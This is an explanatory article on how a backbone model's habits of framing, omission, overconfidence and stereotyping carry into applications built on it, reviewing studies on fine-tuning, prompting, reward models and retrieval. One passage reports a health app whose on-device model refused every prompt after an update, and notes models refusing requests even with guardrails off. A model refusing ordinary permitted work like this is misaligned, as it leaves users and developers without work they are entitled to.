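# How a foundation model's habits of framing, omission and confidence carry into the applications built on it

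## What does an application take from the model it is built on?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models such as GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI had released the year before. Many people now use these models through other organisations' products, such as search assistants and document summarisers. The company behind such a product often writes only the instructions, the screens and the links to its own data, and rents the model. The product is the *application*, its maker is the *builder*, and the general-purpose model inside it is the *backbone model*.

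A foundation model may tend to open stories with the official account, or to state guesses as confidently as facts. A stable tendency like this, visible across many inputs, is a *disposition*. If it carries over into an application, the builder ships a slant that nobody at the company chose. Whether it carries over, and how strongly, depends on how the model acquired it and on what the builder did to the model afterwards.

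### How a backbone model is made

Training starts with *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Because the correct token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and the amount of text can be enormous. Apple (2025) took much of the text for that year's language models from hundreds of billions of web pages and trained its server model on 14 trillion tokens. It filtered out profanity, unsafe material and some kinds of personal data, and used other models to help judge which pages to keep. Choices like these affect which wordings of an event are common in the training text, and so which wording the finished model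 is most likely to produce.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. *Instruction tuning*, which Apple calls supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on examples of requests paired with good replies. People write some of the replies, and other models generate the rest. Besides skills, the examples teach habits, such as how long to make a summary, whether to open it with the decision or the dispute, and when to decline a request.

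The next stage is learning from human preferences, usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In the standard version, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their marks, and further training pushes the backbone towards answers that the second model scores highly. In Apple's 2025 evaluations, adding this stage beat instruction tuning alone by 16 to 9. This stage also brings the raters' tastes into the weights. If raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure over answers that hedge, the model will learn to sound sure.

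### How a builder adapts it

*Adaptation* means fitting a backbone model to a particular task. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats adaptability as a defining characteristic of foundation models. One hypothetical application is a news digest that fetches articles from thirty outlets every morning and sends its readers ten short summaries.

The easiest step for an application's builder is to write a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before every request, such as "Summarise this article in two sentences for a general reader." The builder can also put examples in the prompt, such as three articles with the summaries an editor would want. The model picks up the pattern from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had trained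 GPT-3 specifically to do this or expected that it would.

*Fine-tuning* goes further and resumes training on the builder's own examples, which can shift every weight in the model. Because that is expensive, many builders train an *adapter* instead. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and adds a small correction. A *d*-by-*k* weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and *r* is small. Apple's toolkit for outside developers set *r* to 32. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one.

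Finally, the builder can supply documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a smaller model called an *embedder* turns questions and documents into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. Software finds the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's and pastes them into the prompt, and the backbone model answers from them. The digest might use this to add background from last month's coverage.

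Full fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that changes the original weights. Prompts, examples and retrieved documents change the input, and an adapter adds new weights alongside the original ones. The unchanged weights are the main reason to expect a foundation model's habits to appear in an application's output, but they are far from proof, because a short instruction or a small adapter can change the output a great deal. Only tests on adapted models can show which habits survive.

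### Framing, omission and calibration

Suppose the digest fetches this (invented) item:

> The council voted 5 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library in March. An early staff estimate puts the saving at £400,000 a year. Visits have fallen by a third since 2019. The council halved the library's opening hours in 2020. About 6,000 residents signed a petition against the closure.

*Framing* is presenting facts so that one interpretation stands out, through emphasis, wording or attribution of cause. A summary might begin, "With visits down by a third since 2019, the council voted 5 to 4 to close the Mill Lane library," and then report the shorter hours, the estimate and the petition. It would include every fact, but its opening would suggest that falling demand led to the closure. A summary that opened "Having halved its opening hours in 2020" would suggest that the cut in hours did.

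A second summary might copy only the item's first three sentences, word for word. It would contain no errors, but it would leave out the shorter hours and the petition. *Omission* means leaving out relevant information that was available. In the extreme case, the model refuses to produce any summary.

The third summary has all five sentences but changes one to "The closure is set to save £400,000 a year." The item described that figure as an early estimate, and the summary leaves this out. The problem here is *calibration*, the match between how confident a system's statements are and how often they prove right. When a perfectly calibrated system is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. One sentence cannot show that a system is poorly calibrated, because the estimate might be correct. But if the digest reports a hundred early estimates as settled and thirty turn out wrong, it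 is overconfident.

### Three places a distortion can enter

Suppose the digest's readers complain that the library summary left out the petition. The omission may come from the source material. If the only article the digest fetched that morning was a rewritten council press release that didn't mention the petition, any model would have left it out.

The builder may be responsible instead. Perhaps the software cuts each article at 400 words to save money, and the petition appeared in the ninth paragraph of a longer report. Perhaps the builder asked for "the decision and what it costs" in the system prompt. The ranking rule that picks ten stories from several hundred could also be the cause, if it favours outlets that seldom report protests.

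Or the model may have received the full article and a neutral prompt and still left out the petition. A single case means little, since shortening five sentences to two requires leaving something out. But if the digest keeps the official reason and drops the objection across several hundred stories about closures, and a different backbone model given the same articles and prompt drops it much less often, then the slant is an *inherited distortion*. This is a distortion that would shrink or change if the builder replaced only the backbone model. A *swap test* checks for one by running the same application and inputs on another backbone.

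In practice the causes mix. The builder's two-sentence limit forces the application to leave out a fact, and the backbone's disposition determines which one. Allowing a third sentence might fix the problem without any change to the model. A swap test also detects only differences between models, so if both backbones drop objections equally often, the test won't reveal the habit.

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) distinguished *intrinsic bias*, a property of the foundation model, from *extrinsic harm*, which people suffer in a specific application. Researchers can measure intrinsic bias directly in the model, but it can't harm anyone until someone adapts the model and puts it to use. Their examples concern how models represent people, such as by linking a group with a stereotype or encoding an English-speaking point of view by default. Framing, omission and overconfidence fit the same distinction,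 though they need not treat any group unfairly.

In 2021 it was unclear how closely an application's flaws were tied to those of its foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues state in places that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's flaws, but elsewhere they write only that AI systems "might" inherit the biases of a few such models. They argue for a strong connection on the grounds that the foundation model supplies most of an application's capability and adaptation is light, so the model's properties should largely determine the harms that users meet. This is a prediction based on how the systems are built. In the same chapter, they call for research on how intrinsic biases relate to extrinsic harms, and describe tracing a harm to its source as both crucial and challenging.

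### One model under many applications

Builders find this tracing hard because, of the three possible sources, the backbone is the one they can inspect least. Apple's on-device model is an example. In September 2025, with the iOS 26 phone software, Apple let outside developers call the language model at the core of its own AI features through a programming interface named the Foundation Models framework. Some of the first applications are listed in Apple (2025). SmartGym writes monthly overviews of a user's workouts, Signeasy summarises documents and answers questions about them, Agenda answers questions from the user's own notes, and Train Fitness recommends another exercise when equipment is missing. All of them used the same model, which has 3 billion parameters (weights). The adaptation could be very light. The head of the company behind VLLO, a video editor, said that it had built its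 recommendation features "using only simple prompts", together with Apple's image-analysis software.

Apple has since replaced that model with a family of five, built in collaboration with Google and announced in June 2026. Two run on the device: AFM 3 Core, again with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The other three run on servers, and one of them is for images. Apple specialised all five from a shared foundation. They became available to the public with iOS 27, and MacRumors' *Apple Announces iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) gave its release date as September 14. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* explains that developers can now also call outside models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, through the same interface, so a swap test should be fairly easy to run.

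Builders have limited information about the model itself. Apple's announcement describes the training data by category: publicly available information, licensed or purchased data, open-sourced data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data. These categories are too broad to show which newspapers appeared most in the training data. The developer announcement from Apple (2026) adds that the models were "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models" but doesn't specify what Gemini contributed, so some of the habits could come from Google. The published test results are averages. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of general text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%, which is useful but doesn't show whether AFM 3 Core's summaries favour official accounts.

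Developers have also lost some access to the model. The adapter toolkit for iOS 26 included model files that they could run and train against on their own computers. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked for a version to match iOS 27 and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters. Developers can still write prompts, supply documents, or use a different model. Even with the old files, they could not have learned much about the model's habits, since nobody can identify a tendency to omit objections by reading a table of weights.

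The provider also decides when the model changes. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for developers, lists a new on-device model with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and another with iOS 27. In both cases the model changes when the phone's owner installs the update, and Apple tells developers to test their prompts again. For a while, the same version of an application runs on different models on different phones. A developer who tested the application thoroughly in January tested a model that many users no longer have.

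One developer's health app uses a model to turn users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data into short summaries. According to the developer's forum post, *Foundation Models*, the feature had worked reliably on iOS 26 since early 2026. On the second test version of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt, although the device, code and prompts were the same. The update was in effect a swap test, and the result was total omission. This is a single report about pre-release software, and Apple may have fixed the fault before September. The developer blamed the model and ruled out Apple's guardrails, the separate filters that screen its input and output, because the error was of a different type. That inference is shaky, because Apple had reorganised its error types in the same release. The distinction makes little practical difference to the developer, since Apple provides the guardrails too.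 An Apple engineer also warned in an earlier thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, that the model may refuse some requests even with the guardrails off.

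## Do a model's habits survive fine-tuning and prompting?

The evidence from the health app is one developer's account of one feature. Since about 2020, researchers have run controlled tests of whether a model's habits carry over, mostly on social stereotypes because benchmarks for those already existed. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the name *bias transfer hypothesis* for the hypothesis that stereotypes a model absorbs in pretraining carry over into the task it is later fine-tuned for and cause harm there. They also described a weaker version, which they attributed to Bommasani and colleagues, in which the pretrained model is the main cause of the harm but not the only one.

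### Early tests found little transfer

Steed and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a *masked language model*. Such models learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, and developers at the time commonly fine-tuned them into classifiers. One task was to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each of 28 occupations with "he" or "she". Afterwards, they compared how often the classifier got the occupation right for biographies that had originally used each pronoun.

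The researchers then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its word representations, applied a debiasing algorithm at various strengths, and in one condition used random weights instead of pretrained ones. The associations they had measured in the model changed drastically, but the gaps in the fine-tuned classifier hardly changed. However much debiasing they applied, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he". Because the researchers made the changes themselves, this is causal evidence against the hypothesis.

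A regression across the runs, which shows only correlation, pointed to the fine-tuning data instead. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success on them. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the debiasing algorithm achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Transfer did occur in the other task, which was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Steed and colleagues deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" or "Muslim". A classifier that started from random weights then lost its old pattern of false alarms (the correlation with the original pattern was 0.09), while one that started from the pretrained RoBERTa kept it almost intact (0.93). The fine-tuning data no longer contained these words, so the associations probably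 came from pretraining.

Differences in the size of the fine-tuning set may explain much of the disagreement in this literature. Several hundred thousand biographies contain plenty of stereotypes, so a model fine-tuned on them can pick up stereotypes without inheriting any from the foundation model. A set as small as the one Apple suggested for a basic adapter leaves most subjects uncovered, so more of the foundation model's habits should remain.

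Early results did not all agree. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a reduction in bias from fine-tuning on one task could carry over to another. Researchers first fine-tuned a model with an added objective that reduced bias, then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a different task without that objective. Both this study and the RoBERTa study intervened to reduce bias, but this one retrained the model, whereas the debiasing algorithm in the RoBERTa study edited only the model's word representations.

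Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that many early studies measured bias differently before and after adaptation. In one of their examples, the score before adaptation compared the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and the score after came from a separate classifier applied to different text. A weak correlation between two such scores might only mean that they measure different things. The criticism is fair to studies that relied on correlations, but it has less force against the RoBERTa run that skipped pretraining, because that model had no pretrained stereotypes to transfer.

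### Summarisers and moderation tools

Summarising is closer to what the news digest does. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and replaced the names with ones from other countries. One paragraph was about the French sprinter Antoine Richard. With the name changed to Naoki Tsukahara, it still described "a former athlete from France", but BART, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, wrote in its summary that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

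BART made this kind of error in 27.1% of summaries when the new name was Asian, 13.1% when it was European, 3.7% when it was African and 2.8% when it came from the Americas. The researchers also had the model complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country before it was fine-tuned. The better it matched names to a given country, the more often the fine-tuned summariser wrongly stated that nationality, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across 15 countries.

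The builder's choices changed the error rate a great deal. PEGASUS, a summariser that tends to copy long runs of words from the article, made the error for only 4.6% of Asian names. Training an adapter on BART, instead of updating all its weights, cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, with a small loss in summary quality. But the distribution of errors hardly changed, with Asian names still having the highest rate, followed by European names. BART versions trained on two other news collections also made fewer errors, but the correlation with the original model's guesses was above 0.9 for both.

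The name swap shows that the name alone can cause a model to override what the article states. The link to pretraining is a correlation, and Ladhak and colleagues offer several possible explanations for it, including that names from some countries are easier to recognise from their spelling.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave copies of RoBERTa extra pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text, from either news outlets or Reddit, and then fine-tuned all the copies identically to detect hate speech and misinformation. Only the extra text differed, so the experiment supports a causal claim about its effects. The left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on a political questionnaire from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (most socially liberal) to 10 (most socially conservative). Most of the other shifts were much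 smaller.

The resulting detectors were about equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. Models with left-leaning training were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, while those with right-leaning training did the reverse. In one example, both left-leaning versions classified a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint as true, while the right-leaning versions and the original RoBERTa correctly classified it as false.

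The differences on hate speech were slight. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning models did better on hate speech against dominant groups such as men, but only one of the two did. The right-leaning news version had the best score for men (86.9), and the right-leaning Reddit version had the worst (83.7). The experiment shows that a slant in pretraining can survive identical fine-tuning. It also suggests that the slant may shift a classifier's score for a group by only a point or two, which a builder who checks overall accuracy would miss.

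### What prompting leaves in place

Many builders only write a prompt and never fine-tune the model. Sivakumar and colleagues tested prompting alone on four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B). Their main benchmark was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in the invented example "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late." In the other half, it can refer to only one of them, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse and thanked her."

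The measure of bias, *selection bias*, is the same before and after adaptation. For an occupation *o*,

SB(*o*) = (rate at which the model picks *o* when the pronoun is male) − (rate at which it picks *o* when the pronoun is female).

If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the score for carpenters is +50 percentage points. A negative score means the model leans towards women for that job. The average over all 40 occupations uses absolute values, so a lean towards male carpenters doesn't cancel out a lean towards female nurses.

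Sivakumar and colleagues first measured each model's bias without a task prompt, by checking which of the two occupations it gave the higher probability. Then they put the sentence into a multiple-choice prompt with either no examples (*zero-shot*) or three (*few-shot*). Across occupations, the scores with and without the task prompt correlated at 0.94 or higher for every model.

A correlation this high is easy to misread. It measures whether the occupations keep their relative positions and says nothing about how large the bias is. If prompting halved every score, so that +40, +10 and −30 became +20, +5 and −15, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Something close to this happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell by more than half:

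| Model | Average bias without a task prompt | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Correlation, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 |

An application built on Llama 3 70B would stereotype roughly the same jobs as the model does without a prompt, but much less strongly. With Falcon, the prompt made almost no difference to which jobs the model stereotyped or how strongly.

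The pattern also held after other changes. For Mistral and Falcon, Sivakumar and colleagues compared the pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, with a modest drop in average bias. They also gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 examples in the prompt, some chosen to contradict the stereotypes. The best mixture, which drew most heavily on the occupations where the model was most biased, lowered average bias to 15.1, and the correlation remained at 0.90 or above. On a separate question-answering test, bias transferred much more reliably for some traits than for others. The correlations were very high for age and socioeconomic status but moderate for some other traits, with minimums of 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

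Prompts written specifically to remove the bias had mixed results. On Llama 3 8B, an instruction to avoid bias lowered the average zero-shot bias only from 27.8 to 25.8, and having the model explain the stereotypes or reconsider its answer raised it slightly. A two-step method that first replaces loaded terms with neutral placeholders lowered average bias to 5.7 and the correlation to 0.69, but accuracy on the unambiguous sentences also fell, from 94.9% to 90.3%. On the other three models, the same method left the correlation at 0.88 or higher.

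The most forceful prompts stated the opposite of the stereotype, for instance that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. On Llama 3 8B, this version cut average bias to 9.3 and turned the correlation negative (−0.47), so the remaining bias tended to run the other way. Replacing "most" with "all" produced a correlation of −0.80 on Llama 3 70B but left Falcon's at 0.87. Prompting can evidently overturn a habit in some models, but the builder has to know about the habit in advance and check that the prompt hasn't reversed it.

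Instructions can also shift a broader trait, such as candour. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a series of awkward situations. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker tells the baker from eight remarks such as "not amazing". The researchers explained the choices with a weighted sum,

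*U* = ω_inf·*U*_inf + ω_soc·*U*_soc + ω_pre·*U*_pre,

in which the three terms stand for giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. They then estimated the weights from the models' answers. When the prompt called for informative feedback, or for making the person feel good, the weights of all three companies' models moved in interpretable ways, and by more than people's do under the same instructions. A system prompt that mentions candour can therefore change it substantially. Most system prompts don't mention it.

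The high correlations in *Bias after Prompting* also don't show how much an application's bias depends on its particular backbone. Sivakumar and colleagues state that they make no causal claim, and they compare each model only with itself. The stereotypes of Llama 3 8B match those in US employment statistics, and other models may well have absorbed the same ones. If so, replacing Llama with Falcon would leave an application's bias much the same, despite the correlation of 0.98. Researchers have to change the backbone to measure its effect.

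### Crossing base models with tuning data

The cleanest way to tell whether a habit comes from the base model or the tuning data is to vary the two separately. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) calls this *cross-tuning*. The study took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets originally used to tune them, and trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds. It then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, mostly by comparing their answers to a neutral question and a loaded version of it. In the anchoring test, for example, the loaded version first mentions an irrelevant percentage, and the score reflects how far the model's answer moves in the expected direction.

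Itzhak and colleagues conclude that models' biases come mainly from pretraining. They combined each base model with each instruction dataset, which makes the comparison causal, and found that models with the same base resembled each other more than models tuned on the same data. On the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate and runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, though, so the groups overlap heavily and much of the variation has some other source.

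A model's biases come partly from chance. The researchers retrained each base model on its original data three times and averaged the results. The resulting pattern of biases had a correlation of only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with that of the officially released version. Their training method was also lighter than the original, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a builder who fine-tunes a model once and finds a new slant can't be sure that a second run would produce it.

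Itzhak and colleagues also suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that instruction tuning makes visible. They tested whether a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgement of a valid argument. Before instruction tuning, both models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Afterwards, the official versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning datasets, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. If they are right, a builder can't rule out a habit by testing the pretrained model alone.

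OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two base models. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which other developers had fine-tuned in full, also grouped by base model.

In the second half of their study, Murthy and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on two collections of preference data with two training algorithms, and tracked the politeness weights throughout. Qwen put more weight on accurate information than Llama did under every combination of data and algorithm. The collection that stressed truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information in both models, and the one that stressed harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the movement came in the first quarter of training. The two models generally shifted in parallel without converging, except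 on a measure of how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear. One of the algorithms, PPO, brought all four combinations of model and data to about 0.7 on that measure. Under the other, DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower.

### Reward models start with preferences too

Preference training uses a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. Developers usually build it by fine-tuning an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reward model's scores reflect that language model as well as the raters' preferences.

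The researchers examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer. They then used a word list from psychology to compare two groups of values. *Agency* covers individual achievement (success, freedom, ability), and *communion* covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Over 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten top-scoring answers, the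 Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

These were other developers' models, so the comparison is observational. The researchers next looked for the same split in the language models underneath, and found it in the word probabilities of both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also used a result from the theory of preference training. In the ideal case, the finished model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability

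π_final(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_base(*y*|*x*) · exp(β·*r*(*x*, *y*)),

where *r* is the reward and β controls how strongly it counts. One can run this backwards. For any two models, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is, up to a constant and a scaling factor, the reward that would turn one into the other. For the "greatest thing" question, the imaginary reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom". "Love" came second from the bottom of about 85,000 tokens, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

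The formula also shows that a language model's habits can enter preference training through π_base, the model the developer starts from, and through the reward model *r*, if the developer built it from a language model. A company that tunes a Qwen model with a Llama-based reward model could bring in some of Llama's preferences without deploying Llama.

To test cause and effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. They then varied the amount of data between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs brought the Llama and Gemma versions close together. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion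 even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two did not close with that much data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a training method designed to preserve the original model's language ability, which may also have preserved its preferences.

A hundred thousand preference pairs is far more than most builders can afford. But the figure comes from one pair of small models and one contrast in values, so it does not establish a general threshold.

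### Which stage sets the habit

*Value Drifts* (2025) measured the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training and found that instruction tuning, rather than pretraining, generally set them. The preference training that followed rarely realigned them. Further training can also replace narrower preferences, as happened with the source preferences of a Llama model trained on another model's outputs.

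This conflicts with the reward-model and politeness studies less than it seems to. Both trained models that their makers had already instruction-tuned, so the lasting "base model" effect they found could come partly from that earlier tuning. In all three studies, preference training tended to adjust what was already there. The conflict with the cross-tuning study is more direct, because that study began with models that had only been pretrained and found that the instruction data made much less difference than the base did. But it scored errors in reasoning, while *Value Drifts* measured expressed values, so both findings could be right. Example replies teach a position on a moral question quite directly, while few of them deal with how to weigh an irrelevant number.

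The distinction matters little to a builder who rents a finished model, because both stages are over before the builder gets it. It matters more to a builder who fine-tunes an open model. If example replies set a model's values, fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen replies might replace those values, but if a habit comes from pretraining, choosing a different base model may work better. All the controlled training runs described here used models with 11 billion parameters or fewer, and outside researchers can't repeat them on Claude or Gemini, whose weights are not public.

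### From stereotypes to framing, omission and calibration

None of these experiments measured whether an application inherits framing, omission or calibration. The nationality study came closest, because a summariser's own associations overrode the article, but the resulting errors were factual. The 32 biases in the cross-tuning study include the *framing effect*, which is about how a model responds to the wording it reads, such as whether it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. A model could resist that effect and still write slanted summaries. The cake experiment measured how far a model softens bad news when the truth is known, so a model that was blunt there could still be badly overconfident elsewhere. Tests with one-word or multiple-choice answers can't detect omission.

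There is still a reason to expect inheritance in these areas. With the zero-shot prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7 on the ambiguous WinoBias sentences and 7.3 on the unambiguous ones. The summariser that mostly copied made nationality errors far less often, and RoBERTa's false alarms persisted on words that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. In each case, the model's own habits showed most where the input and the training left the answer open, and a request to summarise the library story in two sentences also leaves a lot open.

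## In a retrieval system, how much slant comes from the model and how much from the documents?

Most of the models in those experiments were not given documents, as they would be in a RAG application. To separate the documents' influence from the model's, researchers have measured the bias of each part of a RAG system and compared it with the bias of the answers.

### One question, step by step

Suppose the news digest adds a search box, and a reader asks why the council is closing the Mill Lane library. As Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues explain in *ReFaRAG*, the builder has already collected documents into a *corpus*, cut them into passages, and run the embedder on every passage. If the corpus contains forty council press releases and two interviews with campaigners, most searches will find press releases. The cutting also affects the answer, because a passage that ends just before the document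 mentions the petition can't bring it in.

The same embedder then processes the reader's question, whose wording can tilt the search. Tang, Deas and colleagues, in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), generated 3,723 pairs of queries, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, about the same aspect of the same news story. They ran the queries through five embedders and a keyword-based method, and all six returned articles that leaned slightly towards the asker's side. The effect was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten with a right-leaning one in every four to nine queries. In a second test, the researchers rewrote patients' health questions with features of African American Language, and all six systems ranked the doctor's actual reply lower on average. The automatic rewriting introduced some errors, which probably exaggerated that gap.

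The search for the closest passages can also amplify a slant in the corpus. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which men were the subject of about three quarters of the biographies in the corpus but 90% of the top search results. Many systems then reorder the results with a *reranker*, which may be another model or a rule set by the builder, such as putting recent articles first.

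The order of the passages in the prompt can affect the answer, and so can the builder's instruction. "Answer only from these articles" leaves less room for the backbone's own associations than "Use these articles if they help." Finally, the backbone writes the answer. A swap test changes only this step, so a slant from any earlier step should remain after the swap, although a different backbone may follow the documents more or less closely.

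### A formula for the system's bias

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tried to predict a system's bias from the bias of its parts. They scored every part in the same way:

*b* = (1/|*S*|) · Σ (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

*S* is a set of documents or answers. For political bias, *b*₁ is 1 if an item expresses a conservative view and 0 otherwise, and *b*₂ is defined the same way for liberal views. The score runs from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). The test had 200 questions, such as how gun control affects public safety, each with one liberal and one conservative answer. A model that chose the liberal answer 150 times and the conservative one 50 times would score −0.5.

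The researchers measured the model's bias *L* without any documents, the embedder's bias *E* from the top document it found for each question, and the system's bias *R* from the model's answers when it had that document. *E* includes any slant in the corpus, since an embedder can only find what is there. They related the three with a linear model:

*R* = *s*·*E* + *L* + ε.

The *sensitivity* *s* is the share of any change in the embedder's bias that reaches the answers. When *s* is 0, none of the documents' slant reaches the answers, and when *s* is 1, all of it does. Kim and colleagues call ε a noise term, meant to cover other influences such as a document's quality or relevance.

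For Llama 3.1 8B, the model alone scored −0.85, the embedder −0.43 and the whole system −0.50. Both parts leaned liberal, yet the system leaned less than the model did on its own. Putting the figures into the formula gives

−0.50 = −0.43*s* − 0.85 + ε, so ε = 0.35 + 0.43*s*.

If *s* is positive, ε must be greater than 0.35. That is a large offset in one direction, whereas noise normally means small errors that average out to about zero. Without this offset, the formula would predict a system at least as liberal as the model alone. The separate scores of the model and the embedder don't determine ε, so the builder has to run the whole system to learn its bias.

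The offset probably arises because a model behaves differently once it has a document. Kim and colleagues measured *L* with the instruction "Choose the best answer" and *R* with "Choose the best answer based on the CONTEXT." *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment in which even unrelated text in the prompt made six models depart from their learned answers in more than 60% of cases. A bias score from a model without documents may therefore greatly overstate how much of that bias remains in a RAG application.

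### What 120 embedders revealed

To find out how strongly the documents affect the answers, Kim and colleagues changed only the embedder. They trained GTE-base, which has 109 million parameters, to place questions closer to conservative documents and further from liberal ones. In separate runs, they did the same with documents about women and men, using questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" They varied the amount of training to produce 60 embedders for each topic, then connected 20 from each set to each of six backbone models, making 240 RAG systems.

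The system's bias rose roughly linearly with the embedder's bias, with slope *s*. Two points are enough to estimate *s*. One is the system's bias with the original embedder, and the other is the embedder bias at which the system's bias reaches zero. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures for politics. They are approximate because the original embedder may not lie exactly on the fitted line.

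| Backbone | Model alone | System, original embedder | Embedder bias that brings the system to zero | Implied *s* | System with a neutral embedder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
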